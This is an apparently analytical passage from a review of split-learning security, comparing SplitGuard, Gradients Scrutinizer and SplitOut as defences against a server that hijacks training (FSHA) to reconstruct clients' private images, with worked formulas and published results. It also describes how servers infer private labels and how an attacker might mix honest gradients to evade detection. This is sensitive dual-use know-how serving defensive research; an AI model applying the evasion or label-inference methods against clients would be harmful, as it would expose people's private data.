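While a network's predictions are uniform, the vector $p - y$ depends only on the label, so random labels produce much the same collection of vectors as correct ones. Once the network has learned something, correct labels give shorter gradients than wrong ones. If it gives the right class a probability of 0.99 and one other class the rest, the gradient with respect to the scores has a length of about 0.014 when the label is correct. When the label is a third class, the length is about 1.41, a hundred times as much.

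Erdoğan and colleagues found that the strength of the signal varies with the task. During the first pass through the data under an honest server, the angle between altered-label and ordinary gradients exceeded the angle between two groups of ordinary gradients by about 60 degrees on MNIST, 30 on Fashion-MNIST and only 10 on the two CIFAR datasets. The difference was larger on tasks the network learned better. They leave out the first 20 to 100 batches, when the network's behaviour is mostly random. The attack also progressed more slowly on CIFAR than on MNIST, which helps the client.

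Comparing gradients within and between classes does not in principle require a trained network, because with uniform predictions the gradients at the scores already have a cosine similarity of 1 within a class and −1/9 between classes. But Fu and colleagues begin at step 50, partly because one of their measures fits a curve to the earlier steps. They make their first decision at step 59, still long before the reconstructions.

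This comparison becomes less reliable near convergence. As $p$ approaches $y$, honest gradients shrink towards zero, and their directions depend increasingly on which wrong classes still get some probability. Liu and Lyu found that their label recovery fluctuated in later passes through Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, and attributed this to vanishing gradients. Altered labels, by contrast, have their largest effect in a well-trained network, but that is also where the server can notice it most easily.

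An attacker might therefore prefer to train honestly for a while before attacking. In *SplitOut*, Erdoğan and colleagues acknowledge that they considered only attacks that begin at the first training step. They leave the detection of later attacks to future work, both for their own method and for earlier ones.

### The same signal reveals private labels

In the private-label setup, the client sends the server a gradient from its last layers, and this gradient also depends on the labels. An honest-but-curious server can therefore infer the labels from the same dependence that the client uses to detect tampering.

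Li and colleagues tried this in a setting where one company holds the data and another the labels. They scored each attack by the probability that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. The length of the gradient alone scored above 0.9, because the network's predictions were usually less confident for the rare positive examples, which made their gradients longer. The direction scored 1, a complete leak, at the training steps they plotted, when the attacker was given the gradient of one positive example.

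With language models, the stolen labels are the client's text. *Gradient Mirage* (2026) proposes a defence against an attack in which the server has a copy of the pretrained last layers from which the client started. The server guesses a label sequence, computes the gradient it would produce, and adjusts the sequence until that gradient matches the one it received. To prevent this, the client computes the outgoing gradient from only some of the words, then randomly changes its length and direction. This also changes what an honest server would send back, so a detection method would have to allow for the missing words and the added noise.

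### Can the server imitate an honest gradient?

Erdoğan and colleagues argue in *SplitGuard* that an attack could escape detection in only two ways. It could learn much of the agreed task, which would probably make it less effective, or it could use a different loss for each label, which clients could prevent by keeping their labels private. But an attacker can sometimes infer private labels, which undermines the second part of this argument. Fu and colleagues cite an attack that recovered 97.5% of the labels after one pass through the data, when the classifier was only about 40% accurate.

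Fu and colleagues also tested how much adding label dependence weakens the attack. Their server trained an honest classifier alongside the discriminator and returned a weighted sum of the two gradients, with a weight of 0.8 on the honest one. They let the attack run without interruption and measured the structural similarity of the reconstructions to the originals. The score fell from 0.70 for plain FSHA to 0.43 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.66 to 0.38 on CelebA, but it did not fall on MNIST. They describe the pictures as degraded but "still reasonably good".

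Premise 5 is therefore too strong as stated, because a server can make its gradients depend on the labels and still steal recognisable images. A client can hope that the mixture remains distinguishable from honest training, as it did in these tests. On MNIST and CelebA, the returned gradients resembled honest ones at first, then took on the usual pattern of FSHA. Fu and colleagues explain that the classifier learns faster than the discriminator, so the classifier's gradients shrink and the attack's gradients come to dominate the sum. However, their server kept the two weights fixed. A server that rescaled both gradients at every step could prevent this drift, but they did not test one.

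## Testing the server with altered labels

A client can test for label dependence by mixing batches with deliberately wrong labels into its training and comparing their gradients with those from ordinary batches. Erdoğan and colleagues built *SplitGuard*, the first method for detecting training-hijacking, on this idea. It is an active check, meaning the client changes what it sends. Liu and colleagues still describe it as a representative defence in their 2026 survey.

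Suppose a classifier for ten classes gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 and divides the rest equally among the other nine. With the true label, the gradient at the final scores is −0.1 for the correct class and about 0.01 for each of the others, so its length is about 0.11. With a wrong label, the entry for the correct class becomes 0.9 and the entry for the class that label names becomes about −0.99, so the length is 1.34. The wrong label makes the gradient almost 13 times as long and turns it by about 135 degrees.

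SplitGuard relies on the claim that, in honest training, gradients from altered labels point in a different direction from ordinary gradients and are longer. Both differences grow as the network learns.

### The procedure

Before training, the client chooses the number $N$ of early batches to ignore, the probability $P_F$ of altering a batch, and the share $B_F$ of labels to alter in such a batch. A training run then goes as follows.

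1. During the first $N$ batches, the client trains as usual and records nothing.
2. Before every later batch, the client decides by chance whether to alter labels, with probability $P_F$.
3. For an altered-label batch, the client replaces a share $B_F$ of the labels with random ones and sends the batch to the server. It records the resulting gradient in a set $F$ but does not update its weights.
4. For an ordinary batch, the client updates its weights and tosses a coin to decide whether to record the gradient in the set $R_1$ or the set $R_2$. Together these make up the set $R$.
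5. After each altered-label batch, the client computes a score from the recorded gradients and decides whether to go on training.

The client discards the updates in step 3 because they would train its layers towards wrong answers. It can identify these updates because it knows which batches it altered. An honest server cannot identify the altered batches, so it trains its own layers on the wrong labels.

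In the private-label setup, the client does not send labels to the server, so it uses the altered labels when it computes the loss itself.

A randomly drawn label may match the original. To prevent this, Erdoğan and colleagues suggested in the 2021 version of their paper that the client add a random whole number from 1 to $L-1$ to the label, where $L$ is the number of classes, wrapping around to zero after the last class. For example, with classes numbered 0 to 9, adding 5 to the label 7 gives 2.

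For each batch, the client records the gradient for its first layer's weights as one vector. It already computes this gradient during backpropagation, using the gradient the server returns. The client's part of the calculation does not use labels, so if the server ignores them, they do not affect the recorded gradient.

### The score

The client compares $F$ with $R$ to see what the altered labels have changed. It also compares $R_1$ with $R_2$, to see how much two groups of ordinary gradients differ by chance. For any two sets $A$ and $B$, it computes the difference between their average lengths,

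$$d(A,B) = \left|\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a \in A} \lVert a \rVert - \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b \in B} \lVert b \rVert\right|$$

and the angle $\theta(A,B)$ between the sum of all gradients in $A$ and the sum of all gradients in $B$. Let $\theta_F$ and $d_F$ be the angle and the length difference between $F$ and $R$, and $\theta_R$ and $d_R$ those between $R_1$ and $R_2$. The client combines these four numbers:

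$$S = \frac{\theta_F\,d_F - \theta_R\,d_R}{d_F + d_R + \varepsilon}$$

The tiny constant $\varepsilon$ only prevents division by zero. Without it, $S$ equals $w\,\theta_F - (1-w)\,\theta_R$, where $w$ is the share of $d_F$ in the sum of the two length differences. So $S$ must lie between $-\pi$ and $\pi$, and the length differences affect $S$ only through their ratio. If the average lengths in $R_1$ and $R_2$ are almost equal, $w$ is close to 1 and $S$ is nearly the angle between $F$ and $R$, however small the other length difference is.

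The sigmoid function converts $S$ into a score between 0 and 1:

$$\text{score} = \sigma(\alpha S)^{\beta}$$

A larger $\alpha$ makes the score rise more steeply with $S$, and a larger $\beta$ lowers every score that is not already close to 1. Erdoğan and colleagues used $\alpha = 7$ and $\beta = 1$ in the 2022 version. With these values, some made-up measurements give the following scores:

| Angle between F and R | Angle between R₁ and R₂ | Length difference, F and R | Length difference, R₁ and R₂ | S | Score |
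|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90° | 30° | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.22 | 0.9998 |
| 40° | 30° | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.39 | 0.94 |
| 40° | 30° | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.88 |
| 30° | 30° | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.50 |

For the top row, the angles in radians are 1.571 and 0.524, so $S = (1.571 \times 0.5 - 0.524 \times 0.1)/0.6 \approx 1.22$. Erdoğan and colleagues treat scores below 0.9 as suspicious, which corresponds to an $S$ of about 0.31. In the middle rows, the angles differ by 10 degrees, as in honest training on the CIFAR datasets. There the result depends on the lengths, and a moderate change in them moves an honest server across the threshold.

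If the server ignores the labels, $F$, $R_1$ and $R_2$ are random samples of the same gradients. The score will still usually be above 0.5, because $F$ is smaller than the other groups. Suppose the client has recorded 100 batches, with 10 in $F$ and 45 in each of the others. Chance differences between the averages of two groups of sizes $n_1$ and $n_2$ are proportional to $\sqrt{1/n_1 + 1/n_2}$. This is 0.33 for $F$ and $R$ but only 0.21 for $R_1$ and $R_2$, so the angle and the length difference between $F$ and $R$ will typically be about 1.6 times as large. If the angle between $R_1$ and $R_2$ is 20 degrees, $S$ is about 0.20 and the score is about 0.81.

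This agrees quite well with the measurements of Erdoğan and colleagues. Under FSHA, the average scores varied a good deal but did not exceed 0.8, while the scores of an honest server were close to 1. As the client collects more gradients, the chance differences shrink and a label-blind server's score should move towards 0.5.

### From scores to a verdict

One low score may be an accident, so a client needs a rule for when to stop. Erdoğan and colleagues tried three, all with a threshold of 0.9:

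- **Fast** reports an attack as soon as the latest score is below the threshold, after a fixed early point.
- **Avg-k** reports an attack if the average of the last $k$ scores is below it.
- **Voting** divides the scores in order into groups of five, averages each group, and reports an attack if more than half of these averages are below it.

With ten groups, Voting requires 50 batches with altered labels, or about 500 batches in total if the client alters one in ten. The first four groups can fail without raising an alarm, so an honest server whose network learns slowly is less likely to be flagged.

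Erdoğan and colleagues tested the rules on a ResNet with four image datasets. They ran the first epoch (one full pass through the training data) 100 times with a probability of 0.1 for altering a batch, and altered every label in the chosen batches. All the rules detected every FSHA run on every dataset. The table gives the false positive rate for honest runs, followed by the average time of detection in attacked runs as a fraction of the epoch:

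| Rule | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.01; 0.016 | 0.09; 0.016 | 0.20; 0.11 | 0.90; 0.12 |
| Avg-10 | 0; 0.14 | 0.03; 0.14 | 0.29; 0.20 | 0.75; 0.14 |
| Avg-20 | 0; 0.24 | 0.01; 0.24 | 0.21; 0.33 | 0.45; 0.26 |
| Voting | 0; 0.55 | 0; 0.55 | 0.02; 0.70 | 0.11; 0.65 |

The Fast rule's perfect true positive rate means little on CIFAR-100, since a rule that flags 90 of 100 honest runs is unlikely to miss an attack. Voting does much better, but it still flags about one honest server in nine on that dataset. It also gives an attacker more than half an epoch before detection.

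False positives increase from MNIST to CIFAR-100 because the network learns less in one epoch. When it still misclassifies most examples, wrong labels do not change the gradients much. Erdoğan and colleagues call the first epoch the worst time for detection and expect better results in later epochs, which they did not test.

Some of the detection times cannot be right. The Fast rule's time on MNIST corresponds to batch 15 of 938, but the client was supposed to ignore the first 20 batches. On CIFAR-100, the Fast rule's average is batch 94, but the client was supposed to ignore the first 100. Avg-10's time on CIFAR-100 is about batch 109, when the client would have sent about one altered-label batch, but the rule needs ten. The times are best treated as rough.

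The parameters have a similar problem. The 2021 version of the paper used $\alpha = 5$ and $\beta = 2$, so a score of 0.9 requires an $S$ of about 0.58, nearly twice what the 2022 version requires. This stricter requirement should produce more false positives, especially on CIFAR-10, yet both versions report identical rates for the three datasets they share. The rates probably belong to only one of the two settings, so a client that copies the parameters may not get the reported rates.

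Fu and colleagues ran SplitGuard with $\alpha = 5$ and $\beta = 2$ on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and CelebA, a dataset of face photographs, and plotted the scores from step 50 to step 150. Plain FSHA scored low on all three datasets, and honest training generally scored high. These results give some independent support for the basic contrast between the two.

### How many labels to alter

Altering every label in a batch gives the strongest signal, but a server that can see the labels can then easily recognise the batch, because a network that normally classifies 98% of digits correctly will suddenly get almost all of them wrong. Erdoğan and colleagues advise clients to alter only as many labels as they need. On MNIST, altering 4 of 64 was enough to bring the honest scores very close to 1, and on Fashion-MNIST the scores took only slightly longer to settle there than with all 64 altered.

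To help with this choice, they estimate the accuracy that the network will appear to have on an altered-label batch:

$$A_F = A\,(1 - B_F) + \frac{B_F\,(1 - A)}{L}$$

Here $A$ is the network's normal accuracy. The first term counts correct predictions on unaltered labels, and the second counts wrong predictions that happen to match an altered label. With 98% accuracy and 4 of 64 labels altered, the formula gives about 91.9%, or about five apparent mistakes in the batch instead of one. This is much less conspicuous than a completely altered batch, though a careful server might still notice it.

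The formula is an approximation. If the client draws each altered label uniformly from all $L$ classes, the label matches any prediction with probability $1/L$, so the last term should be $B_F/L$. If the client always picks a wrong label, a correct prediction can never match it and a wrong prediction matches with probability $1/(L-1)$, so the last term should be $B_F(1-A)/(L-1)$. The published formula leaves out correct predictions, which fits the second case, but divides by $L$, which fits the first.

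The error in the published formula makes little difference with ten classes. In the MNIST example, uniformly random labels would give an accuracy of 92.5%, and labels that are always wrong would give 91.9%, the same as the formula. With two classes, which is common in medical diagnosis, the error can be large. If a two-class network is right 90% of the time and the client alters a whole batch, the apparent accuracy will be 50% with uniformly random labels and 10% with labels that are always wrong, but the formula gives 5%. For a network that guesses at random between two classes, the formula gives a drop from 50% to 25%, although changing the labels cannot make random guessing less accurate.

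The correction doesn't change the practical advice, because $A_F$ still falls as $B_F$ rises under any of the three formulas, as long as the network does better than guessing. Erdoğan and colleagues compare $A_F$ with $A$ to interpret low scores. If $A_F$ is close to $A$, the altered labels make too little difference for the score to be meaningful, and the client should alter more of them or, if it already alters all of them, wait until the network has learned more. If $A_F$ is far below $A$ and the score is still low, the client should stop training.

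The client needs to know $A$ to apply this rule. In the private-label setup, it can measure this accuracy itself. A client that does not have the predictions but knows the architecture can estimate $A$ by training the whole network on its own data. If neither is possible, Erdoğan and colleagues suggest training a linear classifier on the client's outputs to get a lower bound.

Measuring $A$ from the server's outputs has a drawback that they do not discuss. If a hijacking server does not try to classify anything, the client will measure an accuracy close to guessing and, under the rule, keep waiting while the attack continues. A client that uses the rule should therefore limit how long it waits or estimate $A$ from its own training. This drawback does not affect the detection results, because the three tested rules use only the scores.

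Altering few labels also weakens the signal. When Fu and colleagues altered only 16 of the 64 labels in a batch, honest servers' scores dropped, and on CelebA some fell within the range of FSHA's scores. They point out that SplitGuard counts all 64 examples in such a batch as altered, so most of what goes into $F$ comes from the 48 examples with correct labels.

Fu and colleagues propose sorting the gradients by example instead of by batch. The returned gradient contains a separate vector for every example, so the client can put only the vectors of altered examples into $F$ and all others into $R$. They found that, with this change, honest scores stayed well above those of FSHA on all three datasets, even when the client altered only 5% of the labels. This seems a clear improvement, since the client can send far fewer wrong labels and still get a usable signal.

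### The other parameters

Altering more batches gives the client a larger sample of altered-label gradients, but it also sends an honest server more wrong labels and leaves less data for training the client's layers. Ignoring more batches at the start makes the score less noisy but gives an attacker more time. Erdoğan and colleagues ignored 20 batches for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, 50 for CIFAR-10 and 100 for CIFAR-100.

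The best values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on how large $S$ normally gets under an honest server, which varies with the task. A client that knows the architecture can estimate this by training the whole network on some of its own data beforehand. It can then choose $\alpha$ and $\beta$ so that honest scores are close to 1, which allows a stricter threshold, such as 0.95. A client that doesn't know the architecture has to start with values that worked on other tasks, and it has no good way to estimate its false positive rate.

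In *SplitOut*, Erdoğan and colleagues list two weaknesses of their own method, SplitGuard: the number of parameters, and the risk that a server may detect the altered labels and evade the check.

### Do altered labels harm the model?

An honest server cannot tell altered-label batches from ordinary ones, so it trains its layers on wrong labels. Fu and colleagues prefer a passive check partly because, they argue, this training makes the finished model less accurate. They are right about the mechanism, but the size of the effect has to be measured.

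Erdoğan and colleagues compared networks trained with and without SplitGuard for three epochs, with a probability of 0.1 for altering a batch. They gave the client a single convolutional layer, so that the wrong labels affected as much of the network as possible. The table shows the accuracy on test images in per cent, averaged over ten runs:

| Altered labels per batch of 64 | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
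|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.68 | 89.60 | 64.24 | 36.5 |
| 8 | 98.62 | 89.80 | 64.0 | 38.46 |
| 16 | 98.86 | 89.24 | 66.38 | 38.24 |
| 32 | 99.14 | 90.40 | 62.58 | 36.06 |
| 64 | 98.92 | 89.44 | 63.28 | 35.86 |

Accuracy did not consistently fall when labels were altered. Even with all 64 labels altered, it rose slightly on MNIST and fell by less than one percentage point on the other datasets. These figures also include the effect of the client's discarded updates.

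However, the CIFAR-10 results go up by two points with 16 altered labels and down by almost two with 32, which looks like chance variation between runs. If averages can vary this much, the experiment could easily miss a real loss of one point. A large loss is unlikely, at least over three epochs.

The results might differ with longer training. A network with 64% accuracy on CIFAR-10 is far from fully trained, since Gupta and Raskar's split network reached 92%. An accurate network's gradients are much longer for wrong labels than for correct ones, so a few altered labels could dominate the server's updates. A client could avoid this by stopping the check once the network is accurate, but then it would no longer be monitoring the server.

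Wrong labels do not always make a model worse, and may even improve it. In *DisturbLabel*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2016) replaced some of the labels with random ones at every training step and found that this reduced overfitting, in which a network learns its training examples so closely that it does worse on new ones. The benefit may not carry over to SplitGuard, where the wrong labels come in occasional batches and only the server's layers learn from them, whereas in DisturbLabel all layers do.

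On this evidence, Fu and colleagues' objection is weak for short training runs and unresolved for long ones. The objection is stronger for a client with little data, because about a tenth of the batches in each epoch do not train its layers. A client worried about the server's layers can alter fewer labels. Altering 4 of 64 labels in a tenth of the batches makes only about 0.6% of all labels wrong.

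### Running cost

Erdoğan and colleagues found that an epoch on CIFAR-10 took an average of 24.16 seconds with SplitGuard and 19.73 seconds without it, an increase of 22%. The client also discards about one update in ten, so the time per useful update of its layers rises by roughly 35%. Altered-label batches replace ordinary ones, so there is no extra communication within an epoch.

The client needs very little memory. For each set, it only keeps a running sum of the gradients and their average length, so memory use does not grow as training continues. In the experiments, one gradient of the first layer took 2.304 KB (576 numbers at four bytes each). If the client wants to be able to exclude more early batches afterwards, as Erdoğan and colleagues suggest for unclear cases, it must also store the individual gradients, which would take about 2.2 MB for all 938 batches of an MNIST epoch.

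## Comparing gradients within and between classes

A server that receives altered labels may recognise them. Fu and colleagues showed this with their SplitSpy attack, in which the server also trains an honest model and uses it to find labels that look wrong. They concluded that a client should leave its data unchanged and look for a difference that honest training already produces. Their method, Gradients Scrutinizer, compares the returned gradients within each batch. If the server is honest, two examples with the same label should get more similar gradients than two examples with different labels.

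This check is passive: the client sends exactly what it would send without it, so the server cannot notice the test. The server can still assume that clients run such a check and prepare for it. But SplitSpy's method would not work here, because it relies on treating altered examples differently from the rest. This check alters no examples and tests the same gradients that carry out the attack.

The check also avoids SplitGuard's side effects, since the client discards no updates and an honest server never trains on wrong labels. It should work in both the label-sharing and private-label setups, because the client knows its labels either way.

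Comparing the gradients adds little computation. A batch of 64 examples contains 64 × 63 / 2 = 2,016 pairs. With the default cut in Fu and colleagues' network and images of 32 × 32 pixels, each gradient has 8,192 entries, so comparing all pairs takes about 17 million multiplications. For the same batch, a single 3 × 3 convolution between two sets of 64 channels on a 16 × 16 grid takes about 600 million.

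### What the client measures

At every training step, the client computes the cosine similarity of each pair of gradients in the batch. It puts the results into two sets, $S_s$ for pairs with the same label and $S_d$ for pairs with different labels. With ten equally common classes, about 202 of the 2,016 pairs in a batch of 64 have the same label.

The gap $G$ is the average of $S_s$ minus the average of $S_d$. If same-label pairs average 0.7 and different-label pairs average 0.3, the gap is 0.4. A server that ignores labels should produce a gap near zero, although its gradients can still differ by class, as in the example with bags and shoes.

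Fu and colleagues treat the gap as always positive, but under a hijacking server it may fall slightly below zero by chance. The score raises the gap to the power 0.8, which has no real value for a negative number. Many numerical programs then return "not a number", and checking whether that is below the threshold gives false. A program that doesn't handle this case could therefore miss an attack because the gap is so small. Treating negative gaps as zero prevents this.

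The fit error $E$ measures how steadily the similarities develop over time. The client takes the average of $S_s$ at every step so far and fits a quadratic curve to these averages, $a i^2 + b i + c$, where $i$ is the step number. It does the same for $S_d$. Then it measures how far each set of averages is from its curve, and $E$ is the mean of the two results.

The fit error tests how stable training is, and it uses labels only to sort the gradient pairs. It is meant to detect attacks like FSHA because a discriminator and a network trained against each other usually learn less steadily than a classifier. However, an honest server could produce a large fit error if its training is unstable, and a hijacking server could produce a small one if its attack runs smoothly.

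The score also depends on how the fit error is defined. Fu and colleagues use a normalised L2 error, which involves a square root, whereas Erdoğan and colleagues describe it in *SplitOut* as a mean squared error. If the typical distance from the curve is 0.05, the mean squared error is only 0.0025, which the published settings would turn into a much better score. A client reusing those settings should take the calculation from Fu and colleagues' published code.

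To compute the overlap $V$, the client removes the most extreme values at both ends of each set, then divides the length the two ranges share by the length they cover together. If same-label similarities run from 0.4 to 0.9 and different-label similarities from 0.1 to 0.5, the ranges share 0.1 out of 0.8, so $V$ is 0.125. Unlike the gap, the overlap depends on how widely the similarities scatter, so two sets whose averages differ by 0.2 may be completely separate or almost coincide.

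### The combined score

Fu and colleagues first transform the three measurements so that larger values indicate an honest server:

$$\hat G = G^{0.8}, \qquad \hat E = -\ln(9E + e^{-3}), \qquad \hat V = -\ln(0.1V + e^{-1})$$

They then multiply the results, subtract an offset of 0.8 and apply the sigmoid function $\sigma$:

$$\text{score} = \sigma\big(6\,(\hat G \hat E \hat V - 0.8)\big)$$

A score below 0.49 indicates hijacking. The gap and the overlap come from the current step, while the fit error covers all steps so far. Two made-up cases show how the calculation works:

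| | Clear label dependence | Little label dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Gap $G$ | 0.3 | 0.05 |
| Fit error $E$ | 0.005 | 0.05 |
| Overlap $V$ | 0 | 0.8 |
| $\hat G$ | 0.382 | 0.091 |
| $\hat E$ | 2.356 | 0.694 |
| $\hat V$ | 1 | 0.803 |
| Product | 0.899 | 0.051 |
| Score | 0.64 | 0.01 |
| Verdict | Honest | Hijacked |

The overlap has the least influence, since $\hat V$ only falls from 1 to 0.76 even when the two ranges coincide completely. The fit error matters far more, because $\hat E$ is 3 for a perfect fit and reaches zero at an error of about 0.106. Beyond that error, $\hat E$ is negative and a larger gap lowers the score. This has little practical effect, since the client would already have flagged the server at a much smaller error.

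### How large the gap must be

The sigmoid gives 0.49 when its input is −0.04, so an honest server passes only if the product $\hat G \hat E \hat V$ is at least $0.8 - 0.04/6 \approx 0.793$. With a perfect fit and no overlap, $\hat E$ is 3 and $\hat V$ is 1. The gap must then satisfy $G^{0.8} \ge 0.264$, which means that it must be at least 0.19. Under less ideal conditions it has to be larger:

| Fit error | Smallest passing gap, no overlap | Smallest passing gap, complete overlap |
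|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| 0.005 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.45 |
| 0.02 | 0.46 | 0.65 |
| 0.04 | 0.86 | none |

The last entry is "none" because the gap would have to be larger than 1. Fu and colleagues observed no negative similarities between examples with different labels, and if that holds, the gap cannot exceed 1. Under that assumption, no server with a fit error above about 0.045 can pass, however strongly its gradients depend on the labels. A client whose training is unstable for reasons unrelated to tampering could therefore accuse an honest server.

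A minimum gap of 0.19 is much smaller than the gap at the final scores of an untrained ten-class network, which is 1 − (−1/9) ≈ 1.11, but the client measures the gap at the cut layer, where the contrast is weaker. When Liu and Lyu plotted honest gradients from MNIST and CIFAR-10 in three dimensions, the points spread out more as the cut moved towards the raw data. Liu and Lyu could still sort most of the gradients by label, but sorting a large collection into groups is easier than finding a large average difference in similarity.

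Suppose honest training on some task produces a gap of only 0.15 at the cut layer, which puts the score below the threshold. The client will flag the honest server at every step, even if training is stable. Collecting more gradients would make the client surer that the gap is 0.15 but would not raise the score above the threshold. This could affect tasks with many similar classes, such as telling apart related bird species.

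A client could instead test whether the gap is reliably above zero, which would let it recognise weak label dependence after enough batches. But a label-blind server can also produce a small, persistent gap if its gradients happen to differ by class. It is therefore reasonable to require a minimum gap, though it is much less clear that the same minimum suits every task.

Another difficulty is that a batch contains few same-label pairs when there are many classes. A batch of 64 contains about 20 such pairs if there are 100 equally common classes, and only about two if there are 1,000. The average and range of $S_s$ then depend on very few comparisons, and removing extreme values from a set of two makes little sense.

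### Tests on four datasets

Fu and colleagues tested the check on MNIST, CIFAR-10, CelebA and ImageNet, a large collection of varied photographs. They used the ResNet that Pasquini and colleagues had used for FSHA, and gave the server the validation part of each dataset as its own data. The batch size was 64. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was 0.0001 for the discriminator and 0.00001 for all other networks.

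The client started computing scores at step 50 and based each decision on a window of ten steps. It flagged FSHA at step 59 on all four datasets. Step 59 is the end of the first window and the earliest possible decision point, so the result doesn't show how soon the gradients became distinguishable. On MNIST, 59 steps are about 6% of an epoch, while SplitGuard's Avg-10 rule took 14% of an epoch.

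To see what the attacker had gained by then, Fu and colleagues compared its reconstructions at the moment of detection with those it achieved when nobody stopped it. They did this for plain FSHA and for a version with the more stable Wasserstein loss. The table gives the structural similarity to the original images:

| Dataset | FSHA, stopped | FSHA, not stopped | Wasserstein version, stopped | Wasserstein version, not stopped |
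|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.020 | 0.752 | 0.006 | 0.792 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.086 | 0.701 | 0.089 | 0.699 |
| CelebA | 0.064 | 0.663 | 0.069 | 0.678 |
| ImageNet | 0.062 | 0.451 | 0.084 | 0.545 |

When the attack was detected, the reconstructions had almost nothing in common with the private images. SplitGuard did just as well against plain FSHA in Fu and colleagues' own runs on CIFAR-10, where it also stopped the attack at a similarity of 0.086. The reasons to prefer the passive check are therefore that it is harder to notice and leaves the correct labels in place, not that it protects better against an attacker who makes no effort to hide.

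The position of the cut made little difference. Fu and colleagues moved it to three other places in the network on CIFAR-10, and the scores still separated honest from hijacked training. This is some reassurance about the wider scatter that Liu and Lyu saw at early layers, at least for ten classes. (Fu and colleagues also varied the batch size, the balance of the classes and the way several clients train together.)

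On CIFAR-10, any one of the gap, the fit error and the overlap was enough to distinguish plain FSHA from honest training. The fit error did worst against the Wasserstein version of the attack on the same dataset. This weakness is serious because Pasquini and colleagues used a Wasserstein loss in their original experiments. The combined score still detected the attack because the attack's gradients did not depend on the labels. The gap and the overlap did worst on MNIST, against a server that built labels into its discriminator.

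Fu and colleagues argue that combining the measures makes the check much harder to evade. This is plausible because the formula multiplies the three measures, so an attacker has to do reasonably well on all of them, but an honest server has to as well. Adding the fit error may catch an unstable attack that the gap would miss, but it may also flag an unstable honest run.

How often that happens is unknown. Fu and colleagues present their detection results mainly as curves of similarities and scores during training, and don't report true and false positive rates over many runs. The papers on SplitGuard and SplitOut report such rates, based on 50 or 100 runs per setting. If each curve for an honest server comes from one run, four curves above the threshold are weak evidence of a low false alarm rate. A check that wrongly flagged one honest run in five would still pass four honest runs in a row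 about 41% of the time.

Fu and colleagues tested their method on four datasets but not on CIFAR-100, which they used when they examined SplitGuard. CIFAR-100 would have been a particularly useful test because SplitGuard raised most of its false alarms on it, and Liu and Lyu recovered few of its labels from gradients near the input. The result on ImageNet is encouraging, since the full version has even more classes. But if Fu and colleagues used all 1,000 classes, that result depends on about two same-label pairs per batch.

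### The objection about tuning

In *SplitOut*, Erdoğan and colleagues object that Gradients Scrutinizer has too many parameters and no way to learn them from data. They therefore call the method fragile and expect it to generalise less well to new situations. A client has to choose eleven numbers: seven in the formula for the score, plus the threshold, the share of extreme values to remove, the first step and the length of the window. Erdoğan and colleagues accept that the earlier methods, including their own SplitGuard, can be almost perfectly accurate with the correct settings. They argue from the form of the score and do not measure how quickly Gradients Scrutinizer fails when the settings are wrong.

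Fu and colleagues chose their settings using Fashion-MNIST. They adjusted the score so that the gap and the fit error contributed about equally and a small overlap had little effect. They set the threshold on the principle of a support vector machine, a classifier that places its boundary where the margin between two groups is widest. They used the same values on the four test datasets.

This partly answers the objection, because settings that suited only small greyscale pictures of clothing would probably have failed on colour photographs or faces, and these settings did not. Fu and colleagues also tuned the settings on the hardest case among all the attacks in their paper, including the ones they designed to evade the check.

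But the settings were tuned on the hardest of those attacks, so they were not chosen independently of them. Results on the four datasets show that the settings carry over to new images, but are weaker evidence that they carry over to new attacks. The network, batch size and learning rates also stayed the same in the main tests. Shabbir and colleagues point out that methods of this kind depend heavily on the architecture and training setup, because both affect the information in the gradients.

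The learning rate seems the most likely source of trouble. Fu and colleagues trained the honest classifier with a rate of 0.00001, a hundredth of the 0.001 that Erdoğan and colleagues used in their *SplitOut* experiments. Larger updates change the network faster, so the similarities may jump about or rise and level off within the first few dozen steps. A quadratic curve fits neither pattern well, so the fit error would grow and an honest server would need a larger gap to pass. Nobody appears to have measured this effect, but the published settings may not work at a different learning rate.

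Other researchers have tested the method at least once. *A Stealthy Wrongdoer* (2024) presents a new attack by an honest-but-curious server and uses Gradients Scrutinizer to show that FSHA, by contrast, is easy to detect. The client trained MobileNet, a network designed for small devices, on CIFAR-10. The check flagged FSHA before the server could reconstruct the images, so the contrast between honest and hijacked gradients also appeared with a different architecture.

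However, the client had to ignore many more early batches. *A Stealthy Wrongdoer* reports starting the check at step 450 instead of step 50, on the grounds that the check would be unreliable while the network still classifies poorly. Although the gradients at the final scores reflect the labels from the start, the signal at the cut layer may take longer to become clear.

A client can safely start checking late only if the attack is slow. On MNIST, where FSHA needs only about 1,000 steps, a client that waited until step 450 would give the attacker almost half of that time. But starting too early could lead the client to abandon an honest server. The right moment depends on how fast the network learns the task, which the client does not know in advance.

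As with SplitGuard, a client that knows the architecture could do a short training run of its own to learn how large the gap normally is, how well the quadratic curve fits and when the score settles. To place the threshold as Fu and colleagues did, the client would also need hijacked gradients, so it would have to run FSHA against itself.

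## Comparing the server with an honest run on the client's machine

A client that knows the network's architecture can check for tampering without examples of hijacked gradients. In *SplitOut*, which Erdoğan and colleagues published in 2023 and revised in 2024, the client briefly trains the whole network on its own machine and keeps the gradients as examples of honest training. During split learning, it checks whether the gradients the server sends resemble those examples.

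This check is passive, like Gradients Scrutinizer, but it does not test for label dependence. It assumes only that hijacked gradients will look unusual, whatever the attacker's objective. It could therefore catch a server that ignores labels but whose gradients happen to differ by class, like the one in the bag-and-shoe example, and perhaps attacks that nobody has published yet. However, the client needs enough computing power to run the whole network and at least a rough knowledge of the architecture. An honest server's gradients may also look unusual, for example if its part of the network is larger than the client assumed.

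### The procedure

1. Before split learning starts, the client sets aside a small share of its data, such as 1%. It trains its own layers together with a local stand-in for the server's layers on this data for one epoch.
2. It stores the gradient from each batch.
3. During split learning, an outlier detection algorithm compares each new gradient with the stored ones and labels it normal or an outlier.
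4. From the tenth batch on, the client looks at the last ten verdicts. If more than half are outliers, it reports an attack and stops training.

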